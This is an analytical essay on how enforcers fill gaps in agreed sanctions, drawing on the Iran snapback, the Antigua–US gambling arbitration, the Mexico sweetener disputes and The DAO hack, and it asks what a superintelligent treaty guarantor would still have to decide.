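Even a rule against unwritten conditions would leave the guarantor some unusual cases to decide. If a military junta seized power in a listed state and sent the notification while the elected government objected from exile, the guarantor would have to decide which of them speaks for the state. Or suppose one of Iran's rivals pays a government to send a notification it knows is false. That government does not "believe" that Iran is in breach, so the guarantor would have to either investigate what the government believes or treat any signed letter as proof of belief. The parties could agree in advance to accept any signed letter, but a dishonest accuser could then bring back every sanction.

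It is unclear why the 2015 negotiators did not address the accuser's own conduct. According to Polyanskiy's note, they added the snapback only in the final stage of the talks, so they may have overlooked the problem. Or they may have seen it and left it unaddressed because they expected to disagree, which would make the omission what Arbel and Hoffman call a true gap.

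## Antigua against the United States: putting a number on an agreed formula

The snapback brings back every sanction on Iran at once, whether the breach is large or small. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed instead on a formula that fits the sanction to the harm. The formula applies to any broken trade promise, so it needs no list of breaches. In 2007 three arbitrators had to turn the formula into a sum of money in a dispute about online gambling. Antigua and Barbuda put its annual losses at $3.443 billion, the United States put them at about $500,000, and the arbitrators decided on $21 million.

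### The formula

A WTO member that wins a case must first give the loser a reasonable time to change its law. If the loser does nothing, the winner may suspend some of its obligations to the loser, for example by charging higher duties on its goods. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding treats suspension as a last resort.

Article 22 of the Understanding sets two limits on retaliation. The level of suspension must be "equivalent" to the benefits the winner has lost. If an unlawful ban costs a country $50 million of exports a year, it may retaliate up to $50 million a year. The winner must also look for targets in a fixed order, starting with the sector in which the breach occurred. If retaliation there is not "practicable or effective", it may turn to other sectors under the same agreement. If that wouldn't work either, and "the circumstances are serious enough", it may suspend obligations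 under a different agreement.

When the loser objects, arbitrators check the amount and whether the winner followed the order. They cannot examine the nature of the obligations the winner wants to suspend.

The purpose of retaliation is less clear. Tijmes's *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* distinguishes inducing the loser to comply from rebalancing what the two sides give each other. According to Tijmes, WTO rulings treat compliance as the general purpose but have usually put rebalancing first when setting the level of retaliation. Equivalence suits rebalancing better, because a state that gains more from a breach than its victim loses can accept equivalent retaliation and continue the breach.

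### What the United States would have done

Antigua has about 80,000 people, and it estimated that its online betting firms earned at least 80 per cent of their revenue from American customers. The United States had promised to open its market for gambling services under the General Agreement on Trade in Services. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that three federal laws against remote gambling broke this promise. The agreement excuses measures necessary to protect public morals, and the Appellate Body accepted that these laws met that test. But the excuse doesn't cover arbitrary discrimination, and it failed because another statute, on horse racing, meant the United States had not shown that its laws treated foreign and American firms alike. The United States then missed its deadline of 3 April 2006 to comply.

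The Understanding does not explain how to measure the harm, as the arbitrators observed in the WTO's *United States* (2007). Both sides proposed comparing Antigua's actual exports with a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what it would have exported if the United States had complied. But the United States could have complied in several ways, with very different results:

| How the United States is assumed to have complied | Antigua's loss per year |
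|---|---|
| It opens its whole market for remote gambling | $3.443 billion, according to Antigua |
| It opens only remote betting on horse races | $0.5 million, according to the United States; $21 million, according to the arbitrators |
| It bans remote betting on horse races for American firms too | nothing |

Antigua chose the first assumption because the United States had promised full access and had failed to justify its restrictions. The United States called this "extraordinarily unrealistic" and proposed the second. Neither side asked the arbitrators to use the third, although both seemed to accept that a complete ban could count as compliance.

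Two of the three arbitrators agreed with the United States. They thought a counterfactual had to be a reasonable form of compliance, though not necessarily the most likely one. Because the United States had defended its restrictions on moral grounds throughout the dispute, they considered it unreasonable to assume that it would drop them all. The Appellate Body had identified discrimination only in horse racing, and opening that area would have removed the discrimination.

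The third arbitrator disagreed, in what ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* calls a rare dissent. The dissenter reasoned that the Appellate Body had found the laws as a whole unjustified, and that other countries had opened their markets to remote gambling despite presumably having similar moral concerns. The dissenter also doubted that the United States could explain why public morals allowed remote bets on horses but not on anything else. In the dissenter's view, if several counterfactuals were reasonable, the winner could choose one that gave a higher figure.

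Both positions have an awkward consequence. The majority let the United States benefit from a defence it had lost, while the dissenter would have let Antigua count trade that the United States could lawfully have stopped. The word "equivalent" does not settle which is worse. The majority's test seems to have been new. IELP Blog's *Some Comments the US-Antigua Gambling Arbitration* (2008) recalls no such attention to the losing state's policy aims in two earlier arbitrations. The arbitrators therefore made a substantive judgment when they chose the counterfactual, even though the parties had fixed the formula years before.

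A superintelligent guarantor might be able to predict what Congress would have done, but its prediction could leave Antigua with no right to retaliate. In 2005, the arbitrator who set the deadline for compliance thought the United States was leaning towards confirming its prohibitions. If the guarantor became certain that Congress would have banned remote bets on horses as well, it would have to conclude that compliance was worth nothing to Antigua and set equivalent retaliation at zero. The United States could then ignore the ruling without facing retaliation.

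The majority avoided this result partly by declining to ask which form of compliance was most likely. An enforcer could use the most likely form, any reasonable form, or the reasonable form that is best for the victim. This choice determines who bears the cost when a state refuses to comply, and the enforcer would still have to make it even with better predictions.

### How the arbitrators reached $21 million

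The arbitrators also had to estimate how Antigua's firms would have done in a market that never existed. Antigua relied on a consultancy's figures for online gambling revenue and assumed that it would have kept its 2003 share of the world market, 21 per cent, until 2012. It then multiplied the lost revenue by 1.41, a figure from studies of tourism in Barbados, to include effects on the rest of its economy. The Office of the US Trade Representative pointed out in its *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) that the result was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product. Two other models that Antigua submitted gave $2.4 billion and $1.6 billion.

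The United States started from $47 million, the official figure for a broad category of Antigua's service exports in 2001. It took 7 per cent of this as horse racing's share, then reduced the result in proportion to the fall in Antigua's share of the world market, from 50 to 7 per cent. This gives 47 × 0.07 × 7/50, or about $0.46 million. However, the $47 million apparently left out revenue from online gambling, the trade in dispute.

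The arbitrators rejected both methods and complained of being "on shaky grounds solidly laid by the parties". They made two estimates of the revenue that Antigua had lost from American customers since 2001. One used the consultancy's revenue figures. The other multiplied the fall in the number of Antiguan gambling employees by the average revenue per employee at listed gambling companies. They then adjusted both estimates in the same way:

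| Average loss per year, in millions of dollars | From revenue figures | From employment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost since 2001 | 304 | 196 |
| After removing losses to competitors | 164 | 128 |
| Horse racing only, at 11 per cent of gambling | 18 | 14 |
| After adding growth in American demand of 5 per cent a year | 23 | 18 |

The average of the last two figures is $20.5 million, which the arbitrators rounded up to $21 million. The arithmetic is correct, but competent economists could have chosen different inputs. Antigua gained $50 million in 2002 according to the revenue figures, but lost $245 million according to the employment estimate. The arbitrators used 11 per cent for the share of horse racing because it was the worldwide average in the consultancy's data. They thought the American figure of 7 per cent was also among the best approximations available, and using it would have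 reduced the award to about $13 million.

The adjustment for competition was just as debatable. Between 2001 and 2006 Antigua's share of online gambling revenue in Central America, South America and the Caribbean fell from 68 to 34 per cent. The arbitrators assumed that American law affected all these countries similarly, so Antigua would have lost share to its neighbours anyway. Antigua said that American prosecutors had pursued its firms more than others, which would make some of that decline part of the harm.

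Antigua claimed 164 times what the arbitrators awarded. The dispute about how the United States would have complied explains the smaller part of that gap. The arbitrators counted only horse racing, which left 11 per cent of the revenue and reduced the figure about ninefold. The remaining factor of about 18 came from the data and from assumptions about the market.

A guarantor could do much better on this part of the problem. It might examine payment records to reconstruct what each firm had earned, and it could probably predict competition more accurately than three arbitrators with a few years of data. Some of the question would remain hypothetical. If the United States had opened its whole market, American firms would have entered it too, and the arbitrators called any assumption about how Antigua would have fared against them "pure speculation".

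### Retaliation through intellectual property

Antigua wanted to retaliate by suspending its protection of American copyrights, trademarks, designs, patents and trade secrets. These come under a different agreement from gambling services, so Antigua had to go through the whole order of preference. It argued that restrictions on American services would raise prices for Antiguans and barely affect the United States. Even if the two countries stopped trading, the United States would lose about $180 million a year, less than 0.02 per cent of its exports.

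The United States replied that a realistic award would fit within Antigua's imports of services. Those imports, from all countries, were worth about $208 million in 2005, roughly ten times the eventual award. But much of that was transport, travel and insurance, and the island's tourist industry partly depended on these services.

Under Article 22, the winner may move down the list if it "considers" that retaliation higher up would not work. The arbitrators therefore asked only whether Antigua had considered the facts objectively and could plausibly have reached its conclusion, and decided that it had. The snapback has no such check on the accuser's view. If a guarantor followed the WTO's approach, the winner would choose the form of the sanction, but the guarantor would still have to judge whether that choice was plausible.

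The United States also wanted Antigua to explain how it would keep its retaliation below $21 million. Antigua declined, and the arbitrators regretted this but did not insist. They noted that the United States could bring another case if Antigua exceeded the limit.

It would be hard to tell whether Antigua had done so. Suppose it licensed a website to sell American films for $1 each when they normally cost $10. If every sale costs the studio $10, Antigua reaches its limit after 2.1 million sales. But if only one buyer in five would have paid full price, which is perhaps the case, the average loss is $2 a sale and Antigua may sell 10.5 million films. An enforcer would therefore need a counterfactual to measure the harm from the sanction, as the arbitrators had needed one to measure the harm from the breach.

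WTO members authorised the retaliation on 28 January 2013, according to Raja's *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*. This followed years of failed negotiations, according to IP-Watch's *WTO Antigua to Retaliate Against US by Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). Antigua does not appear to have used the authorisation. The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (2026). The award only set a ceiling on Antigua's retaliation and did not order any payment.

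The United States also tried to change its commitments on internet gambling. On the day of the award, the Office of the US Trade Representative said in its *Statement on Internet Gambling* (2007) that the award was "not paramount" because the country was already "clarifying" those commitments, which in practice meant negotiating to withdraw them. A strong guarantor could have imposed the $21 million regardless of the size of either economy. But it would also have had to decide whether the attempt to withdraw the commitments affected what the United States owed in the meantime.

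### How much a court should decide

The gambling arbitrators were supposed to check a number, but they also had to interpret a vague word and supply a method that the Understanding lacked. This mixture is common in trade law. Maggi and Staiger point out in *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* (2011) that economists usually treat trade disputes as enforcement problems, although most WTO disputes seem to concern vague provisions or matters the agreement does not cover.

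Maggi and Staiger model how much governments should let a trade court do. The court could only enforce clear obligations, or it could also interpret vague ones, fill gaps, or grant exceptions to rigid ones. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Role and Design of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* (2008), stresses that governments should choose the treaty's wording and the court's role together. For example, a vague promise is more useful if the court can interpret it, and the power to grant exceptions matters most when promises are rigid.

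A simplified example, not taken from their papers, shows what happens as the court becomes better informed. Suppose a treaty bans a trade restriction that an importing state wants to use. In 30 per cent of cases, an emergency makes the restriction worth 20 to the importer while it costs the exporter 10, so together they gain 10. In the other 70 per cent, it is worth 5 to the importer and costs the exporter 15, so together they lose 10.

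Nobody can describe the difference between these cases well enough to put it in the treaty, but a court can investigate each one. It reaches the right answer with probability *q*, and each investigation costs the parties 1 in total. The importer always asks for an exception, and the court cares only about the combined result. The average results per case are these:

| Role of the court | Combined result |
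|---|---|
| It always enforces the ban | 0 |
| The treaty is silent, so the importer always restricts trade | 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 |
| The court decides whether to grant an exception | 0.3 × 10*q* − 0.7 × 10(1 − *q*) − 1 = 10*q* − 8 |

The parties should let the court judge only if it is right in more than 80 per cent of cases. Compared with strict enforcement, a court that is right in 70 per cent of cases would leave them 1 worse off per case, and a perfect court would leave them 2 better off.

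A superintelligent guarantor is the extreme case, with *q* close to 1. On this reasoning, the parties should give it more discretion than they would give any human court, instead of fixing every sanction in advance. A rigid list protects them from an enforcer's mistakes, so it is less useful if the enforcer rarely makes any.

That conclusion depends heavily on the court's aims. If the guarantor secretly favoured importers and always granted the exception, the combined result would be −5, however much it knew. People who want a fixed list may worry more about whose interests a guarantor would serve than about what it knows. They would also struggle to estimate *q*, because checking the guarantor's answers requires another way to find the right ones.

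The example also assumes that the parties can add up their gains and losses, which is easier for lost exports than for a risk of war or human extinction. Even a correct exception leaves the exporter 10 worse off. States might accept this if each expected to be the importer about half the time, but Antigua could hardly expect to benefit from exceptions as often as the United States. Even a perfectly informed guarantor's decisions would still change who bore a loss.

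The guarantor might rarely have to announce those decisions. A later model, in Maggi and Staiger's *Trade Disputes and Settlement* (2018), lets governments settle early, ask for a ruling, or settle after they receive one. If both sides could predict the guarantor's ruling, they would have good reason to settle and save the cost of a case. The terms would still reflect the ruling they expected, so the guarantor's judgment could shape many agreements without a ruling being issued.

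### Fixing the amount instead

The parties could name a fixed sum, much as PTT and Triple Point agreed a daily rate for delay. If WTO members agreed that any state that ignored a ruling would owe the winner $100 million a year, nobody would need to ask how the United States might have complied, and a guarantor could collect the money at once.

The fixed sum would often be far too high or too low. Antigua would receive nearly five times the harm that the arbitrators found. In another dispute, a ban might be worth $500 million a year to the state that imposed it and cost exporters elsewhere $2 billion. That state would pay the $100 million and keep the ban, whereas a sanction equal to the harm would persuade it to comply. Raising the sum to $2 billion would solve this problem, but it would bankrupt Antigua if Antigua lost a case.

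Maggi and Staiger's *Breach Remedies and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements* compares two ways of structuring trade promises. Under a "liability rule", a state may break its promise if it pays a set price, while under a "property right" it needs the other side's consent. The better choice depends on the economic and contracting conditions. A fixed sum is a form of liability rule in which the price cannot be adjusted to the facts of the case.

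Members could instead fix a percentage of the victim's past exports, so that the sanction grew with the trade affected. Antigua's case shows why they would also have to specify the data. Official statistics recorded zero exports in the category that should have included its gambling services, so a percentage of that figure would have allowed no sanction. The consultancy put Antigua's revenue for 2001 at $2.39 billion in May 2007 and at $1.63 billion that October. A formula based on past exports would also give nothing to a country if the unlawful ban had prevented its industry from starting.

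A more promising option is to fix the counterfactual by requiring arbitrators, in the Understanding itself, to assume that the losing state would have repealed the entire unlawful law. This requirement would have resolved the three arbitrators' disagreement in Antigua's favour, although they would still have had to estimate how Antigua's firms would have fared against American competitors. It would also give a losing state more reason to comply. But the sanction could then far exceed any loss that the state was legally bound to prevent, and the arbitrators understood the rule of equivalence as a guard against punitive retaliation.

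## Mexico's sweetener dispute: what applies when the agreed remedy fails

The arbitrators in Antigua's case had a formula to apply, but in a dispute over sugar between Mexico and the United States, the agreed remedy could begin only after a panel had reported, and nobody ever appointed the panel. Mexico eventually chose its own remedy, a tax on soft drinks. The WTO and three arbitral tribunals then had to decide which rules applied once the agreed procedure had failed. All four ruled against Mexico, but they disagreed about why.

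### Two letters and a missing panel

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect between the United States, Canada and Mexico in January 1994. It phased in free trade in sugar between Mexico and the United States over fifteen years. In the meantime, each could export a limited amount to the other duty-free, and from October 2000 a country with a lasting surplus could export the whole surplus duty-free.

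Mexico's sugar surplus depended on high-fructose corn syrup, which cost less than sugar and was replacing it in soft drinks. The more syrup Mexican bottlers used, the more sugar Mexico had left to export. The American government therefore wanted to count syrup as well as sugar when calculating the surplus, and in late 1993 the two governments exchanged letters to settle the point. *Archer Daniels Midland Company v. The United Mexican States* (2007), a case at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, explains that the letters did not match. The English text counted only the syrup that Mexico consumed, while the Spanish text also counted the syrup it produced. A sentence in the American letter cancelled Mexico's right to export its whole surplus, but Mexico deleted that sentence from the letter it signed.

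Mexico held that the letters had created no agreement, so NAFTA's original terms applied. The United States followed its own letter and admitted 116,000 tonnes duty-free for the year from October 2000, while Mexico put its surplus at about 500,000. The next year the figures were 148,000 and 650,000. This may be what Arbel and Hoffman call a true gap, since the two governments apparently never had a common intention.

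NAFTA provided a remedy. A panel of arbitrators would hear a complaint. If it found a breach and the two sides had not settled within 30 days of its report, the complaining country could suspend benefits "of equivalent effect", much as under WTO rules. Mexico began consultations in 1998 and asked for a panel in August 2000. According to Mexico, the United States then blocked the appointment of panellists. The United States denied that it had broken its obligations. There was no panel report, so Mexico could not use the agreed sanction.

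On 31 December 2001 Mexico's Congress passed a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener except cane sugar. Bottlers could avoid it by going back to sugar, and many did. American companies that made or sold corn syrup in Mexico lost much of their market. The tax lasted five years.

### The general law behind a treaty

When a treaty has no working remedy, international law supplies some defaults. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in its articles on state responsibility, which largely restate customary law, the rules that bind states through settled practice. The main default is the countermeasure. A state that has suffered a breach may stop performing one of its own obligations towards the state responsible. ICSID's *Corn Products International, Inc. v. The United Mexican States* (2008) summarises the conditions. A countermeasure must:

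- respond to an earlier breach of international law
- target the state that committed it
- aim to make that state comply
- be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible
- be proportionate to the injury, taking account of the gravity of the breach and the rights in question
- follow a demand for compliance and an honest attempt to resolve the dispute

A state may not use countermeasures if it can take the matter to a competent court, unless the other state fails to take part in good faith. That exception seems to fit what Mexico alleged. But the articles give no figures, so whoever applies them must decide what is proportionate.

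Article 55 adds that special rules displace these general ones. The American companies argued that NAFTA was such a special regime, and that its members, by agreeing on panels and suspension, had given up the right to retaliate in any other way. Mexico replied that a special regime could not bind a state that had found it impossible to use. Under the companies' argument, a government could escape every sanction by obstructing the panel, while under Mexico's, an impatient government could declare that the procedure had failed and pick its own sanction.

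### The answers Mexico received

The United States challenged the tax at the WTO as discrimination against imports. Mexico asked the WTO panel to decline the case and send the whole dispute to a NAFTA panel. In WTO's *Mexico* (2006), the Appellate Body held that a panel has no discretion to decline a case properly before it. Mexico had also relied on an exception for measures needed "to secure compliance with laws or regulations". The Appellate Body read "laws or regulations" to mean the domestic law of the state invoking the exception, which excluded American obligations under NAFTA. A broader reading would have required the WTO to judge whether members had broken treaties outside its system.

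The panel had reached the same result for a different reason. It thought retaliation between states was too unpredictable to count as securing compliance, but the Appellate Body rejected that reasoning. Roessler's comment on the case, *Mexico*, points out that Mexico had responded to a NAFTA dispute by suspending an obligation under another agreement, rather than by withdrawing NAFTA benefits from American goods.

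NAFTA also let companies bring claims against a government that discriminated against their investments. American companies brought three, and Mexico answered that the tax was a lawful countermeasure against the United States.

The first tribunal to rule, in the Archer Daniels Midland case, accepted that countermeasures could serve as a defence. NAFTA's investment chapter neither allowed nor prohibited them, so the tribunal applied customary law. It had little else to rely on. Losari and Ewing Chow (2013), in *Countermeasures in International Trade Law*, note that no investment agreement contains such a defence.

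Mexico still lost, because the tribunal found that the Mexican Congress had passed the tax to protect sugar growers, not to pressure the United States. The legislative record mentioned the sugar dispute only once, in passing. Mexico's Supreme Court had said the tax was meant to protect the industry, and the economy minister had said the law violated NAFTA.

The tribunal also found the tax disproportionate. It compared kinds of obligation rather than amounts of money, and held that alleged breaches of trade rules between governments did not justify breaking rules that protect investors. Comparing amounts might have favoured Mexico. If each tonne of sugar shut out had cost Mexican producers $200 (an invented figure), the shortfall of 502,000 tonnes in the second year alone would have cost them about $100 million. The three awards against Mexico totalled more than $170 million for five years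 of the tax, although they did not cover every American loss. The articles mention both the injury and the rights in question, so a competent tribunal could have made either comparison. This tribunal ordered Mexico to pay $33.5 million plus interest.

Two months later the Corn Products tribunal rejected the defence at an earlier stage. In its view, NAFTA gave investors rights of their own, and a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that did wrong. Retaliation may lawfully harm a company's interests, for example by closing a market on which it has no legal claim, but it cannot take away the company's rights. The Archer Daniels Midland tribunal had instead held that the duties to treat investors fairly were owed only to their governments, and that companies merely had permission to start a case.

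Mexico had also argued in Corn Products that it needed only to believe honestly that the United States had committed a breach, since states have to act before any court has ruled. The tribunal replied that the breach must be real and that a state retaliates at its own risk. The snapback of sanctions on Iran was instead designed to be triggered by the accuser's belief.

Mexico's explanation of the tax even helped the company prove discrimination. To put pressure on the United States, the tax had to fall mainly on American interests, so Mexico's defence in effect admitted that it had singled them out. The earlier tribunal had relied on the legislative record, but this one doubted how far individual legislators' remarks could show what a whole state intended.

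The third tribunal ruled in favour of Cargill in 2009. According to *Cargill v. Mexico ruling finds three NAFTA breaches* (Peterson, 2011), the arbitrators concluded that Mexico had intended the tax to pressure the United States. The Archer Daniels Midland tribunal had found that Mexico had not proved this intent. Cargill won $77 million, which leaves roughly $60 million of the total for Corn Products.

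These disagreements matter even though Mexico lost every time. Suppose its Congress had declared that the tax would end as soon as a panel met, and had set it to match the lost sugar exports. Mexico would have had a better chance under the law that the Archer Daniels Midland tribunal applied, at least if the United States really had broken NAFTA. Under the Corn Products ruling, it would have had to pay however carefully it designed the tax. Choosing the background rule is therefore a substantive judgment, because it could decide whether Mexico or the investors won.

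None of these bodies decided the original complaint, that the United States had kept out too much sugar. *Revisiting the Availability of Countermeasures in Investment Arbitration* explains that international tribunals often have a narrow jurisdiction but may apply a wide range of law. The investor tribunals could therefore apply the rules on countermeasures, but they had no power to rule on the alleged breach that was supposed to justify one. Mexico asked the Corn Products tribunal to wait until another body had ruled on that breach. The tribunal thought this impracticable, and more than a year after its hearing there was still no ruling.

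A guarantor with authority over all of NAFTA could have heard the sugar complaint itself, but it would then have had to decide what two conflicting letters meant.

### Three default rules and three sanctions

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the American scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner compared several kinds of default rule. The enforcer can supply the term most parties would have chosen, which saves most people the trouble of writing it down. It can try to supply a tailored term, the one these particular parties would have chosen. Or it can apply a "penalty default", a term at least one party would dislike, which gives that party a reason to raise the subject before signing.

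Ayres and Gertner took one example from American sales law, under which a court will supply a reasonable price if a contract omits it but will not enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can state a quantity far more easily than a court can reconstruct it. Ayres and Gertner also discussed *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under that rule, a miller who wants lost profits covered has to tell the carrier what is at stake, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If courts awarded unforeseeable losses too, the miller might keep quiet to get the ordinary price.

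Suppose states A and B each own a million AI chips and sign a treaty that caps AI training. A state that exceeds the cap loses the use of 10 per cent of its chips for a year. Inspectors may visit any data centre, but the treaty lists no sanction for turning them away. A then keeps them out of one site for 60 days.

If the guarantor looks for the usual term, it might find that most comparable treaties take 1 per cent of a state's chips for each month of obstruction. A would then lose 2 per cent. If the guarantor asks what A and B would have agreed, it might conclude from their negotiations that B would have insisted on at least 4 per cent and A would have refused more than 8. It could then choose the midpoint, 6 per cent. If A was the stronger side and the guarantor followed the approach Ben-Shahar explored, it could choose 4 per cent instead. Under a penalty default, A might lose 25 per cent.

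That last figure makes sense if A knew something that B did not. Suppose A had a secret military project at the site and saw an even chance that it would one day have to turn inspectors away. Raising the subject would have cost A concessions worth 40,000 chips, and the two states would then have agreed on a sanction of 60,000. A's expected loss from speaking up is 40,000 plus half of 60,000, or 70,000. Its expected losses from silence are these:

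| Default rule | Sanction for A, in chips | Expected loss from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Usual term, 2% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Tailored term, 6% | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Penalty default, 25% | 250,000 | 125,000 |

A raises the subject only under the penalty default, because it would lose more than 70,000 chips by staying silent only under that default. Any default above 14 per cent would have the same effect. The event is the same in every row, but the largest sanction is more than twelve times the smallest.

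A superintelligent guarantor might estimate the tailored term very accurately, but it would still have to decide whether to use that term or the usual one. If it chose the usual term, it would also have to decide which treaties were comparable.

Another problem is that a penalty default works only if the parties know about it before they sign. If the guarantor picks 25 per cent after A has shut out the inspectors, A can no longer raise the subject in the negotiations, so the sanction is harsh without serving its purpose. A penalty default would also be a poor rule if A had no secret and neither side had thought about access. Ayres and Gertner's approach depends on why the contract is silent, which the guarantor would have to judge from the evidence.

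### No entry, no sanction

The guarantor could avoid these choices by applying no sanction unless the menu lists one. This rule is attractive because states would know they faced no sanctions beyond those listed, and the guarantor would not need a theory of default rules. Criminal courts follow a similar principle when they refuse to punish acts that no law had forbidden.

But the rule favours whoever commits an unlisted breach. Suppose A has secretly exceeded the training cap. It loses 100,000 chips if it admits the inspectors and none if it turns them away. Any state that breaks the cap would therefore keep the inspectors out, and the listed sanction would rarely apply. Similarly, if Mexico's account of the sugar dispute is right, the United States could avoid NAFTA's sanction by obstructing the panel, and the treaty listed no separate sanction for obstruction.

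It is also unclear what B may do when the guarantor does nothing. Under the general law, B could take countermeasures. If the guarantor permits them, B chooses the sanction, within whatever limit the guarantor thinks proportionate. If the guarantor prevents them, A is better off than it would be with no guarantor, because B can no longer retaliate. A guarantor strong enough to keep the peace would have to choose between these outcomes. The parties could ban retaliation in the treaty, but then any unlisted breach would go unpunished.

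### Asking the parties again

The guarantor could also avoid making policy by asking A and B to negotiate a sanction for turning inspectors away, then applying whatever they agreed. This respects their authority more than any guess about what they would have wanted.

By then, however, everyone knows which state committed the breach. Suppose keeping the inspectors out is worth 10,000 chips a month to A, and the two states will eventually agree on a sanction of 60,000. If A settles after two months, it has gained 20,000 chips and loses 60,000. If it draws out the talks for a year, it gains 120,000 and still loses only 60,000, and B goes that whole year without knowing what is in the building.

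The sugar dispute shows how long a settlement can take. Mexico and the United States began consultations in 1998 and settled in July 2006. In the years between, the United States admitted less sugar than Mexico thought it had been promised, and Mexico in turn imposed a tax that put American companies at a disadvantage for five of those years. Under the settlement, Mexico would repeal the tax and free trade in sweeteners would begin in January 2008.

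A deadline would help, but the parties would have to say what happens if they miss it. If A would lose nothing at the deadline, it has no reason to offer anything, and if it would lose 25 per cent of its chips, B has little reason to accept much less. The guarantor could reduce A's gain from delay by switching off some of A's chips during the talks, but if it switched off enough of them, B might prefer the talks to go on. So renegotiation still needs a default, which will largely determine what the two states agree.

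### Letting the parties choose the default

The best reply is that the parties should also choose the default that applies when a sanction fails. This works for gaps they can describe. NAFTA's members could have let an outsider appoint the panel if a government did not do its part within 30 days. The panel could then have ruled on the two letters, and Mexico could have used the agreed sanction if it had won. The members could also have added a sentence saying whether a countermeasure against a state affects claims by its companies, which would have settled the main disagreement between the Archer Daniels Midland and Corn Products tribunals.

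A and B could likewise add an entry for turning inspectors away. If the penalty were the loss of at least 10 per cent of a state's chips, a state that had exceeded the cap would gain nothing by keeping them out. The guarantor might still have to decide whether a flooded road counts as turning inspectors away, but it would not have to decide the size of the penalty.

The parties could cover gaps they cannot describe with a general default, such as the loss of 5 per cent of a state's chips for a year for any breach not on the list. They would then have chosen the sanction themselves, and a state could not easily escape punishment because its breach was unlisted. The guarantor would still have to decide whether A had broken the treaty, whether some other entry already covered the event, and how many breaches there were. Keeping inspectors out for 60 days might count as one breach, in which case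 A would lose 50,000 chips, or as a separate breach each day, in which case A would lose every chip it has.

The parties could specify how to count, but a single rate would still suit some breaches badly. The same 5 per cent would apply to a report filed a day late and to a new training method that made the cap pointless. A and B might prefer a more flexible default, under which an unlisted breach incurs the sanction for the listed breach it most resembles. Suppose that, under the menu, a state loses 1 per cent of its chips for withholding a report and 10 per cent for exceeding the training cap. If A turns inspectors away, it withholds information, as it would by withholding a report, but it may also be concealing a run above the cap. Although A and B agreed to the rule, the guarantor would still have to decide which breach this most resembled, and so whether A lost 10,000 chips or 100,000.

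## The DAO: a contract that executed itself and was then undone

All the disputes so far arose because somebody had to read an agreement before applying it. A smart contract appears to remove that step, because it is a computer program that holds the parties' money and pays it out when the conditions in its code are met. In 2016, somebody took about 3.6 million ether, a digital currency, from The DAO, an investment fund run by such a program, using the program only as its code allowed. The people who ran the underlying network then changed its records to return the money, although the fund's terms did not provide for this.

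### A contract with no reader

In *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (2019), the law professor James Grimmelmann compares a smart contract to a vending machine. The machine releases a packet of sweets when a customer inserts $1.50, so the sale needs no judge, and nobody can bribe or threaten it. But its owner can reprogram it, and a thief can break the glass.

Smart contracts usually run on a blockchain to avoid these weaknesses. A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add a new entry only if it follows their shared rules. Ethereum, the blockchain The DAO used, stores programs as well as payments. Each computer runs every program itself and checks that its result matches the others', so no single operator can alter a contract or refuse to carry it out.

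Sklaroff (2020) explains in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* that supporters hope smart contracts will avoid the cost of lawyers and judges and the ambiguity of written language. Smart contracts are the purest form of the idea that parties can choose every consequence in advance. The parties write the conditions and the payments, and the enforcer has no discretion because it is a machine that only runs their code.

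One difficulty is that a program on a blockchain has no direct access to events outside it. Suppose the restaurant's supplier had locked £5,000 in a smart contract that paid out £100 for each day of delay. Somebody would have to tell the program when the oven arrived. Programmers call this source an oracle, and it can be a trusted person, a data feed or a vote. If the oven came without its gas connector, the oracle would have to decide whether that counted as "delivered", so the smart contract would have moved the argument to the oracle without settling it.

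The DAO largely avoided this difficulty when it paid out investors. It held only ether, and the program could check for itself how much it held and how much it owed each investor.

### How the attacker took the ether

The DAO worked like a venture capital fund whose investors voted on each project. Its published terms referred readers to the code at a particular address on the Ethereum blockchain. Under those terms, no other document could "modify or add any additional obligations or guarantees", and the code would prevail if the English description disagreed with it.

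An investor who wanted to leave could take out a share of the ether. In simplified form, the program did this in three steps:

1. It looked up the investor's balance.
2. It sent the investor that amount of ether.
3. It reduced the balance to zero.

The flaw was that The DAO sent the money before updating the balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which may start running as soon as the ether arrives. The attacker's program requested the withdrawal again at that moment, and because The DAO's records still showed the old balance, it paid a second time. An attacker with a balance of 100 ether who withdrew it thirty times this way would receive 3,000. Updating the balance first would have prevented this.

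Grimmelmann puts the loss at about $60 million. An open letter soon appeared from someone who claimed to be the attacker, though nobody confirmed the claim. The writer argued that the repeated payments were a feature of the code, that the terms made the code the whole agreement, and that taking the ether back would be theft.

This argument is hard to answer on the terms as written. The investors obviously never meant to let one person withdraw the same share many times, but they had agreed that nothing outside the code counted. The result also did not depend on anyone's judgment, since every computer on the network ran the program and got the same answer. This is how a complete list of sanctions is supposed to work, but most of the people involved found the outcome unacceptable.

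### A remedy on nobody's list

The code sent the ether to a new fund, and the attacker could not withdraw it from there for several weeks. Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about whether to intervene. In an online poll that weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter held, a large majority favoured returning the money, but only a small fraction of all ether took part. The poll was not binding, and the people who ran the network's computers still had to decide whether to install new software.

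In July 2016 most of the network adopted new software that accepted a special entry unwinding The DAO and returning the funds to the investors. Programmers call such a change a "hard fork" because computers that keep the old rules reject the new entries, and the blockchain can split in two.

Ethereum did split. A minority thought the change betrayed the purpose of smart contracts, so they refused it and kept the original record going under the name Ethereum Classic. On that record the attack still happened and the attacker kept the ether, while on Ethereum the investors got it back. "Code is law" became a rallying cry for smart contracts, according to *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023), which cites Ethereum Classic's page on the phrase.

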